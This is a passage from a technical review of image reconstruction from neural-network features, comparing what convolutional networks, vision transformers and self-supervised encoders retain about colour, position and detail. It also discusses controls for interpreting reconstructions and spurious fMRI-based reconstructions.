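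The three networks also lose detail at different rates. VGG-M's reconstructions are sharper than AlexNet's because it has more filters, and its first filters are smaller and move in shorter steps. VGG-VD-16, which has 13 convolutional layers with very small filters, loses detail more gradually. Reconstructions from its last three convolutional layers resemble those from conv5 in the other two networks, although about three times as many layers separate them from the image. The fox's eyes and nose are clearer in VGG-VD-16's reconstruction than in VGG-M's.

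The number of layers is therefore a poor guide to how much information a code has lost. The size of a unit's receptive field, the area of the image that can affect it, may be a better one. Receptive fields are 163 pixels wide at AlexNet's conv5 and between 132 and 196 pixels wide at VGG-VD-16's last three convolutions, and neighbouring units are 16 pixels apart in both networks. This comparison is suggestive at best, because it involves only a few networks and they differ in other ways too.

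### Inverting part of a layer

Mahendran and Vedaldi also used masks to invert parts of a layer. In one experiment, they kept only a central window of 5 × 5 positions in each convolutional layer of CaffeNet. A unit in conv3 has a receptive field 99 pixels wide, so five units in a row, 16 pixels apart, cover 99 + 4 × 16 = 163 pixels. A unit in conv5 has a receptive field 163 pixels wide, so five in a row cover 163 + 64 = 227 pixels, the whole width of the image.

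The smoothness penalty flattens any area that doesn't affect the chosen units, so the reconstruction shows which part of the image they respond to. In some layers, that part was much smaller than the 5 × 5 window's full receptive field. One probable reason is that pixels at the centre of a receptive field can affect a unit by many more routes than pixels at its edge. After five successive convolutions, each three pixels wide, a unit's receptive field is 11 pixels wide. The central pixel can affect the unit by 51 routes, and each of the two outermost pixels by only one.

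However, pixels in the flat area may still affect the units. If a pixel's effect is slight, the penalty can outweigh it and flatten the pixel anyway. The reconstructions therefore show only where the influence is strong.

The other experiment inverted one group of filters at a time. AlexNet's designers had divided its early filters into two groups, which exchange no information until after the second convolutional layer. Inverting one group produced soft areas of colour, and inverting the other produced sharp edges in light and dark. A layer's code can therefore keep both colour and fine detail without any one group of filters keeping both. Nothing in the network's training explicitly encouraged this separation of colour from edges.

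### Colour, position and the small class scores

The decoders recovered more from the deep layers. Dosovitskiy and Brox found that the pixel error roughly doubled between conv5 and fc6, where Mahendran and Vedaldi's reconstructions also changed most. But even the reconstructions from fc8, though blurred, had the right colours and large objects in roughly the right places. Dosovitskiy and Brox concluded that deep layers are much less invariant to colour and position than one might expect of a classifier.

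Mixing the codes of two photographs gives further evidence of a change between conv5 and fc6. Given a code halfway between two conv5 codes, the decoder produced one photograph laid over the other. With fc6 codes, it produced a single coherent image at each step, which changed smoothly from one photograph into the other as the mix shifted. This is consistent with conv5 still describing each place in the image separately, while fc6 describes the image as a whole.

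A correct colour alone is weak evidence that the features preserve colour, since decoders also coloured grass green from descriptions without colour. Dosovitskiy and Brox's experiment with an apple is stronger evidence. They changed the hue of a photograph of a red apple to make green and blue versions, then decoded the fc8 scores of all three. The decoder reproduced each colour accurately. Because blue apples are rare in photographs, a decoder that relied only on the apple's shape would have made it red or green, so the blue must have come from the scores. The experiment also showed that colour can matter a good deal for AlexNet's classification, which helps explain why the network preserves it.

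Dosovitskiy and Brox then tested which class scores the decoder was using. In one test, they kept the five largest scores and set the other 995 to zero. In another, they set only the five largest to zero. The quality of the reconstruction depended much more on the 995 small scores than on the top five. They connect this with what Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called "dark knowledge", the information in the probabilities of unlikely classes.

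The way a classifier turns scores into probabilities helps to explain how unlikely classes can be so informative. The probability of class i is

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

where sᵢ is its score and the sum runs over all the classes. Suppose the network gives "strawberry" a probability of 0.0001 for a red apple and 0.000002 for a green one. Neither value has any practical effect on the classification. But the first is 50 times the second, which means a difference of about 3.9 between the scores if the sum is the same. Hundreds of such differences can reveal the colours and textures in a photograph, even when its most likely class stays the same.

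The comparison shows that a good reconstruction doesn't need the top predictions. It doesn't show that a small score is individually more informative than a large one, because it compares 995 scores with five. A code with 995 zeros is also unlike any code the decoder was trained on, which could make the picture worse for reasons unrelated to the missing information.

### The pattern of active units

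After the ReLUs in fc6 and fc7, each unit's value is either zero or positive. To test whether the sizes of the positive values matter, Dosovitskiy and Brox replaced them all with one number, chosen to keep the code's Euclidean length the same. For instance, the code (0, 3, 0, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0, 3.54, 0, 3.54).

Keeping only which units were active, and not how strongly, hardly changed the reconstructions from fc7 and changed those from fc6 even less. In fc6, the list of active units contained nearly all the information the decoder could use. That list takes up at most 4,096 bits (512 bytes), about 1/300 of the size of the input image at one byte per pixel value.

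The decoder received the exact values during training and would have learned to use them if they had reduced its error much, so the result is good evidence that they add little to this kind of picture. But the decoder's pictures from fc6 were blurred, and the exact values may still hold finer information that it couldn't turn into pixels.

Setting a random half of the activations to zero hurt the reconstructions more than removing the exact values did. This was true even in fc6 and fc7, where AlexNet was trained with dropout, which randomly sets activations to zero. When Dosovitskiy and Brox combined the two changes, zeroing a random half of the activations and giving the rest a single value, reconstructions from these layers got substantially worse. Zeroing the weakest half of the active units instead made them only slightly worse. They suggest that the size of an activation in these layers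 indicates how important the unit is, although its exact value matters little for the reconstruction.

### How much classification training discards

A code can lose information because the layer has too few numbers to hold it, or because training for classification doesn't reward keeping it. To tell these causes apart, Dosovitskiy and Brox compared their decoders with autoencoders that use the same layers but learn all their weights by reproducing images. The autoencoders reconstructed images almost perfectly from conv5. Their reconstructions from the fully connected layers were blurred, but far less than those made with AlexNet's original weights. Most of the loss in the deep layers therefore comes from AlexNet's training for classification, not from the size of its codes.

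Some of the loss comes from the network's design. The autoencoders' error was fairly high even at conv1 and lowest at conv4, even though conv4 receives its information through conv1. Dosovitskiy and Brox explain that the first layer's stride of four and the pooling after it lose a lot of information, whatever the weights. The deeper autoencoders have more layers in which to learn what photographs look like, so they fill in the missing detail slightly better. Removing the stride of four reduced the error a lot.

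The gap between a decoder and an autoencoder only estimates the information lost. AlexNet's codes may contain information in a form that the decoder can't recover, because they weren't trained together with the decoder as an autoencoder's codes are.

Darlow and Storkey (2020), in *What Information Does a ResNet Compress?*, made a related comparison on a small ResNet with images 32 pixels square, and followed it throughout training. They estimated the mutual information between images and activations, which measures how much knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other. They used the bound

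I(x; h) ≥ E[log q(x | h)] − E[log p(x)]

Here x is an image, h is its activations at one layer, and q(x | h) is the probability that a trained decoder gives to the true image. The second term is unknown, but it depends only on the images, so it is the same for every layer and at every stage of training. The estimate therefore rises and falls with the first term alone.

In the classifier, the estimate rose for the first five to ten passes through the training set and then fell. By the end of training, it had fallen from its peak by 267 nats (about 385 bits) per image at the output of the second of the network's three stages, by 120 nats at the output of the third, and by 67 nats after the final pooling. Images generated from the third stage's activations show what the network had discarded. After ten passes, the samples for a photograph of a horse kept details such as the background colour.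 After 200 passes, they varied more but still showed a horse.

The estimate also fell in the autoencoder, whose only task was to reproduce the image. Darlow and Storkey found this surprising, and suggest that the network may discard some information to make its code easier to decode. If so, an autoencoder is an imperfect standard for what a layer could hold. They also describe their estimate as a measure of usable information, so a fall could mean that the information became harder for the decoder to use, not that it was lost.

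### Why the search lost what the decoders recovered

Dosovitskiy and Brox note that their results partly conflict with Mahendran and Vedaldi's. Both teams inverted nearly identical networks, but the reconstructions from deep layers by Mahendran and Vedaldi's search completely lost colour and position. Dosovitskiy and Brox's decoders recovered both, so the codes must have contained some information about at least the colour of the blue apple, which raises the question of why the search did not recover it.

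Search and decoder reconstructions differ partly because the search can return any image that matches the code, while a decoder learns only from photographs. A picture full of flamingo parts at several sizes can match a deep code well, and the smoothness penalty does not rule it out. Such pictures are very rare among photographs, so they contribute almost nothing to a decoder's output. The penalty also treats all colours alike, but a decoder has learned which colours usually go with which codes.

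Another reason is that the search tolerates some mismatch. Suppose an image is a row of four pixels, and the encoder outputs two numbers: the sum of all four, and a tenth of the difference between the right-hand pair and the left-hand pair. An object on the left, (10, 10, 0, 0), has the code (20, −2), and one on the right, (0, 0, 10, 10), has the code (20, 2). A decoder trained on both images can use the sign of the second number to put the object on the correct side every time.

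The search might instead return (5, 5, 5, 5), whose code is (20, 0). If the object was on the right, this row has a normalised squared error of 4/404, or about 1%, and a smoothness penalty of zero. If the penalty is scaled to equal 1 for the true photograph and C is 1, the best row has all four pixels within 0.1 of 5. That row no longer shows the object's position, although the code determined it exactly. With C = 100, the best row is about (1, 3, 7, 9), which clearly shows the object on the right.

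Mahendran and Vedaldi used their strongest priors for the deepest layers. If colour and position account for only a small part of the distance between deep codes, their reconstructions could lose both and still have a low error. Raising C, the weight on matching the code, could help recover them, but in a real network it also lets in noise.

Averaging also helps the decoder, which shows an object that is probably near the centre as a blur there, whereas the search produces an image with the object in one position. The search's images look somewhat sharper than the decoder's for the early layers, but even there they have a much higher pixel error because their colours and small details don't exactly match the original.

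Recovering colour and position doesn't require averaging, though. The sharper decoders that Dosovitskiy and Brox trained in 2016 also recovered them from the class probabilities, along with texture. Like the earlier decoders, these use a prior learned from photographs, which probably matters more than averaging.

Both sets of results can be right, because a deep code leaves colour and position largely open among all possible images but narrows them down considerably among photographs. The evidence is better for colour than for position. Photographers tend to put their subject near the middle, so a decoder can often get the rough position right by guessing. A test for position like the one with the blue apple would have to move an object to an unusual place and leave everything else the same.

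### Later convolutional networks

Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, repeated the inversion of class scores on ResNet-152 and Inception-V3, which are much more accurate classifiers than AlexNet. Their generator takes the 1,000 scores and 120 random numbers and outputs a 64×64-pixel image. A discriminator rates how real the image looks and how well it fits the scores. Training uses no pixel loss, so the output isn't pushed towards an average, and changing the random numbers gives a different image for the same scores.

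Reconstructions kept colour, texture and the general background, as they had with AlexNet, but not the exact positions of things or the number of objects, such as players in a hockey scene. Left and right could also be swapped. With different random numbers, a dog's body appeared sometimes to the left of its face and sometimes to the right, but the images were never upside down. Teterwak and colleagues suggest that the classifiers lost this information because they were trained partly on mirrored and shifted photographs. The loss supports the idea that deep codes preserve position only roughly.

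Four people then compared pairs of reconstructions for 64 photographs and chose the one closer to the original. "Robust" means the classifier had adversarial training.

| First option | Second option | Chose the first |
|---|---|---|
| New generator, robust ResNet-152 | Dosovitskiy and Brox's 2016 method, robust ResNet-152 | 87.5% |
| New generator, robust ResNet-152 | New generator, standard ResNet-152 | 76.5% |
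| New generator, standard ResNet-152 | New generator, standard Inception-V3 | 52.7% |

The first row supports Teterwak and colleagues' view that earlier reconstructions looked poor because the inversion methods were weak, not because the scores had lost the information. In the eleven reconstructions from AlexNet's class scores that Dosovitskiy and Brox printed, a person could identify only about half of the objects. LPIPS, a perceptual measure on which lower is better, slightly favoured the older method (0.309 against 0.314). Teterwak and colleagues attribute this to the older method's training loss, which is very similar to LPIPS.

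A direct search gives better images with a robust encoder, but this could be because the encoder's gradients are more useful or because its codes contain more information. The generator doesn't use the encoder's gradients, so its better images in the second row suggest that robust codes do keep more of what people notice. The third row amounts to 135 choices out of 256, which is well within what chance would produce, so it is very weak evidence that ResNet-152 preserves more detail than Inception-V3.

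Teterwak and colleagues ran reconstructions from the standard ResNet-152 back through the classifier. The reconstruction received the same class as the original for 49.3% of correctly classified photographs and 29.9% of misclassified ones. Both figures are well below the 80% that Mahendran and Vedaldi usually reached on AlexNet. This is not surprising, because Mahendran and Vedaldi's search compares codes at every step and the generator never does. The reconstructions of misclassified photographs looked about as faithful as the others. Teterwak and colleagues infer that the network usually represents such photographs well but draws the boundary between classes in the wrong place.

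More recently, Neukirch and colleagues used a diffusion model to reconstruct images from the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50. The reconstructions had the right layout, but their colours and textures were much less accurate than those from ConvNeXt. Neukirch and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences between the two networks' codes. However, the activations of the ResNet-50 reconstructions matched the target only loosely, so the generator may have missed colour information that the code contained. This is more plausible because colour survived all the way to the class scores in ResNet-152.

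## What vision transformers and self-supervised encoders keep

A vision transformer keeps a correspondence between tokens and places in the image through its last layer, whereas individual activations in AlexNet lose it at fc6, the first fully connected layer. The transformer cuts the image into squares, often 16 pixels wide, and multiplies each square's pixel values by a matrix of weights to get a vector, the patch token. It then adds numbers that encode the square's position. Every later layer updates each token with a weighted average of information from all the tokens, then processes each one separately. The last layer still outputs one token per square. Many transformers also have a CLS token, which starts out the same for every image and takes in information from the patch tokens at each layer.

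CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2 usually have this design, but their training differs. CLIP learns from photographs with captions. A second network turns the captions into vectors, and training brings each photograph's summary vector closer to its own caption's vector than to those of other captions. SigLIP is trained to classify each pairing of a photograph and a caption separately as a match or not. SigLIP2 adds writing captions, predicting the tokens of hidden parts of the image, and self-distillation, in which the network learns to match the output of a slowly changing copy of itself. DINOv2 uses no captions. It combines self-distillation between different crops of a photograph with predicting the tokens of hidden squares. None of these tasks rewards a network for reproducing pixels.

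### The size of the code

The base version of CLIP turns a 224 × 224 pixel image into a 14 × 14 grid of tokens with 768 numbers each. That makes 150,528 numbers, exactly as many as the image has (224 × 224 × 3), because each token corresponds to a colour square 16 pixels wide, which also has 768 values. DINOv2's squares are 14 pixels wide, so it turns the 588 pixel values in each square into 768 numbers. Both codes are therefore large enough to hold all the information in the image, unlike the 1,000 outputs of AlexNet's last layer.

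Many of these numbers could still be redundant. Calvo-González and Fleuret measured one kind of redundancy with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. For squares of pixels, 21 of 588 directions account for 95% of the variance, because neighbouring pixels are similar. For DINOv2's tokens, 594 of 768 directions are needed to reach 95%, so there is little redundancy of this kind within a token.

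Neighbouring tokens tend to be similar, so there is much more repetition between tokens. Calvo-González and Fleuret trained a network to compress DINOv2's 256 patch tokens into 32 vectors of 128 numbers and then restore them. The compressed code has 4,096 numbers, as many as AlexNet's fc6 and 1/48 as many as the original tokens. Decoding the restored tokens gave an rFID of 0.77, compared with 0.62 for the original tokens, though rFID could miss some of the lost detail.

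Boduljak, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *VFMF*, used inversion to test what compression removes from features. They trained a decoder to turn a DINO encoder's features into images, then gave it features that had been compressed and restored. The images were blurry after PCA compression but much better after compression by a trained network. PCA discards the directions with the least variance, so some of the image's fine detail probably lies in those directions.

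### Which training keeps more of the image

Allakhverdov and colleagues trained the same kind of decoder for the last layer of each of these encoders:

| Encoder | Image width in pixels | Patch tokens | Main training task |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, five versions | 224 | 196 | Matching images with captions |
| SigLIP | 224 to 512 | 196 to 1,024 | Matching images with captions |
| SigLIP2 | 224 to 512 | 196 to 1,024 | The same, plus captioning, self-distillation and hidden parts |
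| InternViT, two versions | 448 | 1,024 | Matching images with text, then working with a language model |
| DINOv2 | 518 | 1,369 | Self-distillation and hidden parts |
| SAM | 1,024 | 4,096 | Outlining objects |

They used either CLIP or SigLIP2 to turn each original and its reconstruction into vectors, then calculated the cosine similarity of the two. SigLIP2's reconstructions scored higher than SigLIP's at all four image sizes, whether CLIP or SigLIP2 computed the vectors. The least certain difference was at 384 pixels, with vectors from SigLIP2. If the two encoders were equally good, a difference that large would occur by chance about once in 4,500 tests. The differences are therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, but these probabilities don't measure their size.

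SigLIP2 might score reconstructions from its own features too highly, but CLIP gave the same ranking, so this bias can't explain the whole result. A more serious limitation is that both models were trained to match images with text, so they can give a high score to a picture of the right object even if its details are wrong. The decoder minimises squared pixel error, so pixel error would have measured the detail it recovered more directly.

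Allakhverdov and colleagues conclude that training on image-based tasks preserves more of the image. The comparison between SigLIP and SigLIP2 supports this fairly well, because the two share an architecture. But SigLIP2 added three tasks at once, so the result doesn't show which helped. SigLIP2 also learned from captions in many languages, while SigLIP learned only from English captions in the same collection.

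The comparison among the other encoders is harder to interpret. InternViT, SAM and the 512-pixel SigLIP2 gave especially good reconstructions, and all three take large images. InternViT learned mainly from text, so its result is better evidence that large images help than that image-based training helps.

Larger images gave better reconstructions even within the SigLIP2 family, where every size has one activation per pixel value. This is probably partly because each square covers a smaller part of the scene and contains less detail. The choice of judges may also have helped, because they take images of 224 and 256 pixels. A larger reconstruction has to be shrunk first, which averages out small errors.

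### Swapping colours by rotating the features

Allakhverdov and colleagues also tested how the tokens represent colour. They swapped the red and blue values of 1,024 photographs and ran both versions through SigLIP2. Then they looked for a single matrix Q that would turn each original token f into the corresponding token f* of the swapped photograph:

minimise Σ ‖Qf − f*‖², with QᵀQ = I

The condition on the right makes Q orthogonal, so it can rotate or reflect the tokens but can't change their lengths or the angles between them. Q must also restore the token when applied twice, because swapping red and blue twice restores the photograph.

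To illustrate how this could work, suppose a token has only two numbers, red plus blue and red minus blue. A square with red at 4 and blue at 1 has the token (5, 3). Swapping the colours gives (5, −3), so Q leaves the first number unchanged and reverses the sign of the second. A real token spreads colour over many of its 768 numbers, so Q has to be estimated from examples.

When Allakhverdov and colleagues applied Q to the tokens of new photographs and decoded the result, the pictures had red and blue swapped and looked almost identical to reconstructions of photographs whose red and blue channels had been swapped before encoding. The same matrix worked for every token, regardless of the object it showed or its position in the image. They then estimated a matrix without the two conditions. It still left most directions nearly unchanged or nearly reversed, so the pattern comes from the encoder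 and not just from the conditions.

This is good evidence that SigLIP2's patch tokens contain colour. If the encoder discarded colour, both versions of a photograph would have the same tokens, and Q would change nothing. The decoder was trained only on ordinary photographs, so it would be unlikely to produce swapped colours unless the tokens specified them. The test resembles Dosovitskiy and Brox's with the blue apple, though the evidence again consists of example pictures judged by eye.

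A second matrix, estimated from photographs with slightly weaker blue, removed more blue with each application. A third turned the tokens of greyscale photographs into approximate tokens of the colour originals. This worked well for skin, trees, grass and sky, which have predictable colours. A greyscale photograph doesn't contain those colours, so the matrix must have supplied them based on what the tokens represent.

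### CLS and register tokens

Calvo-González and Fleuret used the deep image prior to invert DINOv2's CLS token for a photograph of a dog. The reconstruction kept the photograph's texture and general meaning, but not the dog's pose or position. Inverting the four register tokens recovered slightly more structure, but objects were still in the wrong places and facing the wrong way.

The layout missing from DINOv2's CLS tokens has been attributed to the random changes made to images during training. Suppose one crop of a photograph shows a dog large and on the left, while another shows it small, on the right and mirrored. Training rewards the network for giving both crops similar CLS tokens, so any record of the dog's size, position or direction makes the tokens match less closely.

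The size of the CLS token is a less likely explanation. Its 768 numbers can't determine every pixel, but they could easily record where a dog is and which way it faces. Crops and flips explain the loss of position and direction better than the loss of pose, because a sitting dog is still sitting after either change. The network may lose pose because pose doesn't help it match crops, or the search may have failed to recover it.

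In 2024, Timothée Darcet and colleagues found that vision transformers were storing information about the whole image in some patch tokens from plain background areas, so they added register tokens to hold that information instead. DINOv2's training doesn't directly compare the registers of different crops, which may be why the registers keep a little more layout than the CLS token does.

The evidence is a single set of pictures, and a bad reconstruction can also result from a failed search rather than lost information. *Readout Representation* (2025) applied the deep image prior to several layers of a large CLIP model and often got a single flat colour, whatever the layer. The early layers of a transformer still contain nearly all of the image, so such a result can't mean that the information was gone. Calvo-González and Fleuret's search recovered texture and meaning, so it didn't fail in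 this way, but it may still have missed some of the layout.

Patch tokens are much better for reconstruction. Decoders recover a photograph's layout, and usually its colours, from DINOv2's patch tokens. Part of DINOv2's training is to predict the token of each hidden square, which favours tokens that describe their own part of the image. Neukirch and colleagues similarly got much better reconstructions from SwinV2's full grid of features than from the average of the grid.

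A token that is worse for reconstruction can still be better for recognition. Calvo-González and Fleuret classified photographs by finding the most similar labeled ones, comparing either their CLS tokens or the averages of their patch tokens.

| Task | CLS token | Average of patch tokens |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classes | 81.9% | 74.3% |
| Cat and dog breeds | 94.5% | 76.1% |
| Textures | 76.8% | 77.1% |

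The CLS token was much better for breeds but no better for textures. A breed doesn't depend on where the animal stands or which way it faces, so ignoring those details may make photographs of the same breed easier to match.

### How recovery changes with depth

Rathjens, Reyhanian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion*, inverted several transformers one stage at a time. They trained a small inverse network for each stage to predict the stage's input from its output, then ran these networks one after another. This takes fewer parameters than training a separate decoder from each layer to the pixels. For a network with p parameters and n equal stages, the inverse networks need p parameters in total, while separate decoders that mirror the network need (n + 1)p/2, or 2.5p for four stages.

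Rathjens and colleagues mainly compared ViT, a standard vision transformer trained as a classifier, with DETR, which finds objects and draws boxes around them. Reconstruction error rose with depth in both, but ViT's was always much lower. ViT's reconstructions kept fine detail and colour up to its last layer. DETR's were already somewhat blurred after its first stage, a ResNet-50. In later stages they lost more detail, and objects drifted towards typical shapes and colours. When the researchers gave a scene unusual colours, ViT's reconstructions kept them, but those from DETR's transformer layers changed them to more typical ones.

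ViT's good reconstructions show that training for classification doesn't by itself remove colour and detail. DETR differs from ViT in both its task and its first stage, so comparing the two doesn't show which difference causes DETR to lose information.

From DETR's third stage onwards, the reconstructions had a higher pixel error than a constant average image, although they still showed recognisable objects. A decoder trained directly on pixel error could always output the average image, so it shouldn't do worse than that. The extra error must come from the chain of inverse networks, each of which minimises the error in the previous stage's activations and passes its mistakes on. Some of the typical shapes may also come from the inverse networks, which were trained on ordinary photographs.

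Even a simple stage can be hard to invert. ViT's first stage only multiplies each square's pixel values by a matrix, so in principle a second matrix could undo it exactly. Rathjens and colleagues found that this exact inverse greatly magnified small errors in the tokens, so they used a trained network instead. To see how an exact inverse magnifies errors, suppose a token records a pattern's strength multiplied by 0.001. An error of 0.01 in the token then becomes an error of 10 in the pattern.

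*Generation as Reverse Encoding* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares decoding from an early layer with decoding from the last layer. Its main purpose is to generate images by producing deep features first, then shallow ones, then pixels.

| | Early layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | DINOv3, large | DINOv2, base |
| Numbers given to the decoder | 32,768 | 196,608 |
| Decoder parameters | 89 million | 415 million |
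| PSNR | 30.25 dB | 18.09 dB |
| Typical pixel error, on a scale of 0 to 255 | 8 | 32 |

The early layer, the eighth of 24, gave a far more accurate image than the last, even though its decoder was smaller and received only a sixth as many numbers. In one example, a grey hat came back grey from the early layer but red from the last. Depth probably accounts for much of the difference, but the encoders and decoder training also differed. Shi and colleagues used a layer trained for reconstruction to reduce the early features from 1,024 numbers per position to 128, which favoured information that helped recover pixels. Singh and colleagues found similar evidence with one encoder, where adding the outputs of earlier layers to the last layer's greatly reduced pixel error.

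Rathjens and colleagues found gradual change across the transformer layers of ViT and DETR. But Shi and colleagues compared the CLS tokens of different layers in other encoders and found an early group and a late group, with high similarity within each group and a clear transition between them. These findings are compatible because a CLS token can change direction sharply from one layer to the next while the patch tokens still contain most of the same image.

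An image's meaning is easier to extract from deeper layers, but its pixels are harder to recover. *CapRecover* (2025) generated captions from the intermediate features of CLIP and ResNet-50, and captions from deeper layers shared more words with the correct ones. Deeper layers can't contain more information about the image than shallower ones, because they receive all of it through them, but they encode it in a form that a caption generator can use more easily.

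### Changing one sparse feature at a time

Reconstructions can help show what one part of a code represents, as well as what the whole code contains. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, trained sparse autoencoders on patch tokens from the next-to-last layer of DINOv3 and SigLIP2. Each autoencoder represents a token of 1,024 numbers using 16,384 features, of which about 32 are active at a time. Researchers usually interpret a feature by looking at the images that activate it most. But if those images all show flying birds with pale tails, the feature could represent the tail's colour, its shape or the flying.

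Gu and colleagues therefore changed the feature and looked at the effect on the reconstruction. Each feature k has a direction w_k, a vector that the autoencoder multiplies by the feature's activation z_k and adds when it rebuilds the token. They replaced the token h with

h′ = h + (γ − 1) z_k w_k

If z_k is 3, then γ = 0 subtracts 3w_k and removes the feature, γ = 1 changes nothing, and γ = 2 adds 3w_k and doubles the feature. Starting from the original token avoids adding the autoencoder's own errors. Only the tokens where the feature was strongest were changed. They were then run through the encoder's last layer, and the result was decoded. In the bird example, strengthening the feature made the tail whiter, which suggests that the feature represents white tail feathers.

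To test whether such pictures help, they gave GPT-5.6-Terra, a language model that accepts images, some evidence about a feature and two new photographs, and asked which photograph activated the feature more. The photographs were similar overall but differed greatly in how strongly they activated the feature. Each score comes from 5,000 pairs, five for each of 1,000 features, and guessing would be right half the time.

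| Evidence about the feature | Birds, DINOv3 | Birds, SigLIP2 | ImageNet, DINOv3 | ImageNet, SigLIP2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8% | 59.8% | 74.1% | 71.1% |
| Images with high activation | 66.3% | 61.0% | 74.7% | 71.8% |
| High activation and changed reconstructions | 68.2% | 63.8% | 71.4% | 72.3% |
| Images with high and low activation | 73.0% | 67.9% | 76.9% | 73.5% |
| All three kinds of image | 74.8% | 69.2% | 76.2% | 73.9% |

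Gu and colleagues also tested a second bird collection and a collection of cars. Adding the changed reconstructions to the images with high and low activation improved the score in seven of the eight combinations of encoder and collection, by 0.4 to 1.8 points. In the eighth, DINOv3 on ImageNet, the score fell by 0.7. Random variation in a single score is about 0.6 points, so the smallest gains could be due to chance, but the overall pattern suggests a small real benefit. Adding images with low activation to those with high activation helped considerably more, raising the score by 6.7 points for birds with DINOv3.

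The decoder accepts only patch tokens, so Gu and colleagues had to study features of the CLS token indirectly. They calculated which patch features most influenced a CLS feature, then moved the patch tokens along a weighted sum of those features' directions. For one CLS feature from photographs of cars, this made the headlights taller and brighter. When they followed the CLS feature's gradient directly instead, the images soon collapsed, much as an unconstrained pixel search ends in noise. With the weighted sum, they could make much larger changes without this collapse.

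They then ran the changed images back through the encoder to check whether the intended feature had changed. It moved in the right direction 87.0% of the time for CLS features but only 64.4% for patch features, where chance would give about 50%. Many of the pictures for patch features therefore don't reliably show what the feature represents. One possible reason is that there may be no image that would make the encoder produce exactly the changed combination of tokens. The decoder still outputs a picture, and its learned prior may change other things in it too.

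### What shared features disclose

Weinzaepfel and colleagues' warning about sharing SIFT descriptors also applies to features from current encoders. The typical error in Shi and colleagues' reconstructions, 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, is small enough that people and places would usually remain recognisable. Keeping only the last layer's tokens makes colours and fine detail less exact but preserves much of the scene, and even a CLS token can reveal the subject. Features stored or shared in place of private photographs therefore need as much protection as the photographs themselves.

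## How much of a reconstruction comes from the activations

Someone who decodes leaked features gets a complete picture but can't tell from it which details came from the features and which the decoder added. Researchers who invert a layer to study it have the same problem. They tend to draw three conclusions, each of which can be wrong for a different reason: that the features contain a detail because the picture shows it, that the features have lost a detail because the picture lacks it, and that the network uses a detail because the features contain it.

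### Why each inference can fail

A detail in the reconstruction may come from the prior. In the four-pixel example, the code (4, 8) contains only the sum of each pair of pixels. The smoothest row that matches it is (1.67, 2.33, 3.67, 4.33), and the rise within each pair comes from the smoothness penalty. A learned prior can supply far more detail, as the HOG decoders did when they coloured grass green.

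The phrase "the code holds colour" is also ambiguous. Suppose half of the surfaces in a collection of photographs are green, but 95% of the surfaces with a grassy texture are. Knowing that a surface has this texture reduces the uncertainty about whether it is green from 1 bit to 0.29 bits, so a greyscale description of texture carries information about colour in a statistical sense. But if someone painted the grass purple at the same brightness, the description would stay the same. People who claim that a layer keeps colour usually mean that changing the colour alone would change the code, and a correctly coloured reconstruction isn't enough to show that.

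A detail missing from a reconstruction may still be in the activations, because the search or decoder may have been too weak to recover it. Mahendran and Vedaldi's reconstructions from AlexNet's deepest layers lost colours that Dosovitskiy and Brox's decoders recovered from nearly identical activations.

A layer can hold information that the network doesn't use. Suppose a layer outputs one number for shape and one for colour, and the next layer multiplies the colour number by zero. Inversion could recover the colour perfectly, but changing the colour would not affect the network's answer. Inversion runs only the layers up to the one being inverted, while whether the network uses a detail depends on the layers after it.

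### Controls and what they rule out

Several checks can catch these errors, but each has a gap.

| Control | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Feature-space error of the finished image | The search failed, or the prior pulled the image away from the code | Details that the code doesn't constrain |
| Several random starts or samples | Details that the code leaves open | Details that the prior supplies every time |
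| The same procedure on an untrained encoder | Results that don't depend on what the encoder learned | Whether those results come from the prior or the code |
| Shuffled or mismatched codes | Pictures that look right whatever the code | Details that the prior infers from the code |
| Images unlike the prior's training data | Familiar details that replace unusual ones | Whether the code or the inversion method is at fault |
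| Reading a property directly from the code | Information that the picture fails to show | Whether the network uses it |

A layer with random weights and more outputs than inputs usually preserves most of the image, so a good picture from an untrained encoder can come from the activations rather than the prior. If the untrained encoder gives a good picture, a good picture from the trained layer is not evidence of what the network learned to keep.

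Mismatched codes can also give false reassurance, because a detail can change with the code and still come from the prior. If someone replaces the code (4, 8) with (8, 4), the smoothest row becomes (4.33, 3.67, 2.33, 1.67). The brighter pair is now on the left, as it should be, but the slope within each pair has also reversed, although neither code contains any information about that slope.

Changing only the detail in question is more informative. The rows (0, 4, 8, 0) and (4, 0, 0, 8) differ only in the order within each pair, so they have the same pair sums and identical codes. Any inversion method that starts from the same noise must therefore return the same picture for both. Dosovitskiy and Brox ran a test of this kind with red, green and blue apples, and the reconstructions did change.

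### Pictures that show more than the code

Some of the clearest failures come from attempts to reconstruct what a person is seeing from a brain scan. Functional MRI measures activity at thousands of small locations in the brain, called voxels. A regression model, the translator, predicts the image's features from the voxel activity, and a generator turns those features into a picture. Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, tested two such methods that combine CLIP features with text-to-image diffusion models. They compared these methods with iCNN, an older method that predicts VGG19 activations and then inverts them using a pretrained generator.

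Both diffusion methods were developed on the Natural Scene Dataset, which contains 30,000 brain responses from each of eight people. On that dataset, their pictures matched the kind of scene in the photograph, and one method also reproduced most of the layout. Shirakawa and colleagues then tried a second dataset, Deeprecon, whose test photographs belong to categories absent from the training set. The diffusion pictures still looked realistic but were much less accurate. When the person had viewed plain geometric shapes, the diffusion methods produced realistic scenes. The pictures from iCNN stayed close to the originals on both datasets.

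As a control, Shirakawa and colleagues also shuffled each voxel's values among the test photographs, which should destroy any link between the brain data and the pictures. They then generated five images for each photograph and selected the one most similar to it, as one of the original studies had done. They still obtained convincing matches.

The selection explains part of this, because choosing the best match requires the original photograph. The photographs in this dataset fall into only about 40 groups, such as aeroplanes, giraffes and tennis. If the groups were equally common, a generator that picked one at random would have a 2.5% chance of picking the right one in one attempt and about a 12% chance in five. Shirakawa and colleagues illustrate the result with examples, which don't show how often shuffled data does this well.

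The translator narrows the choice further. When all the features are predicted from the same voxels, linear regression always gives

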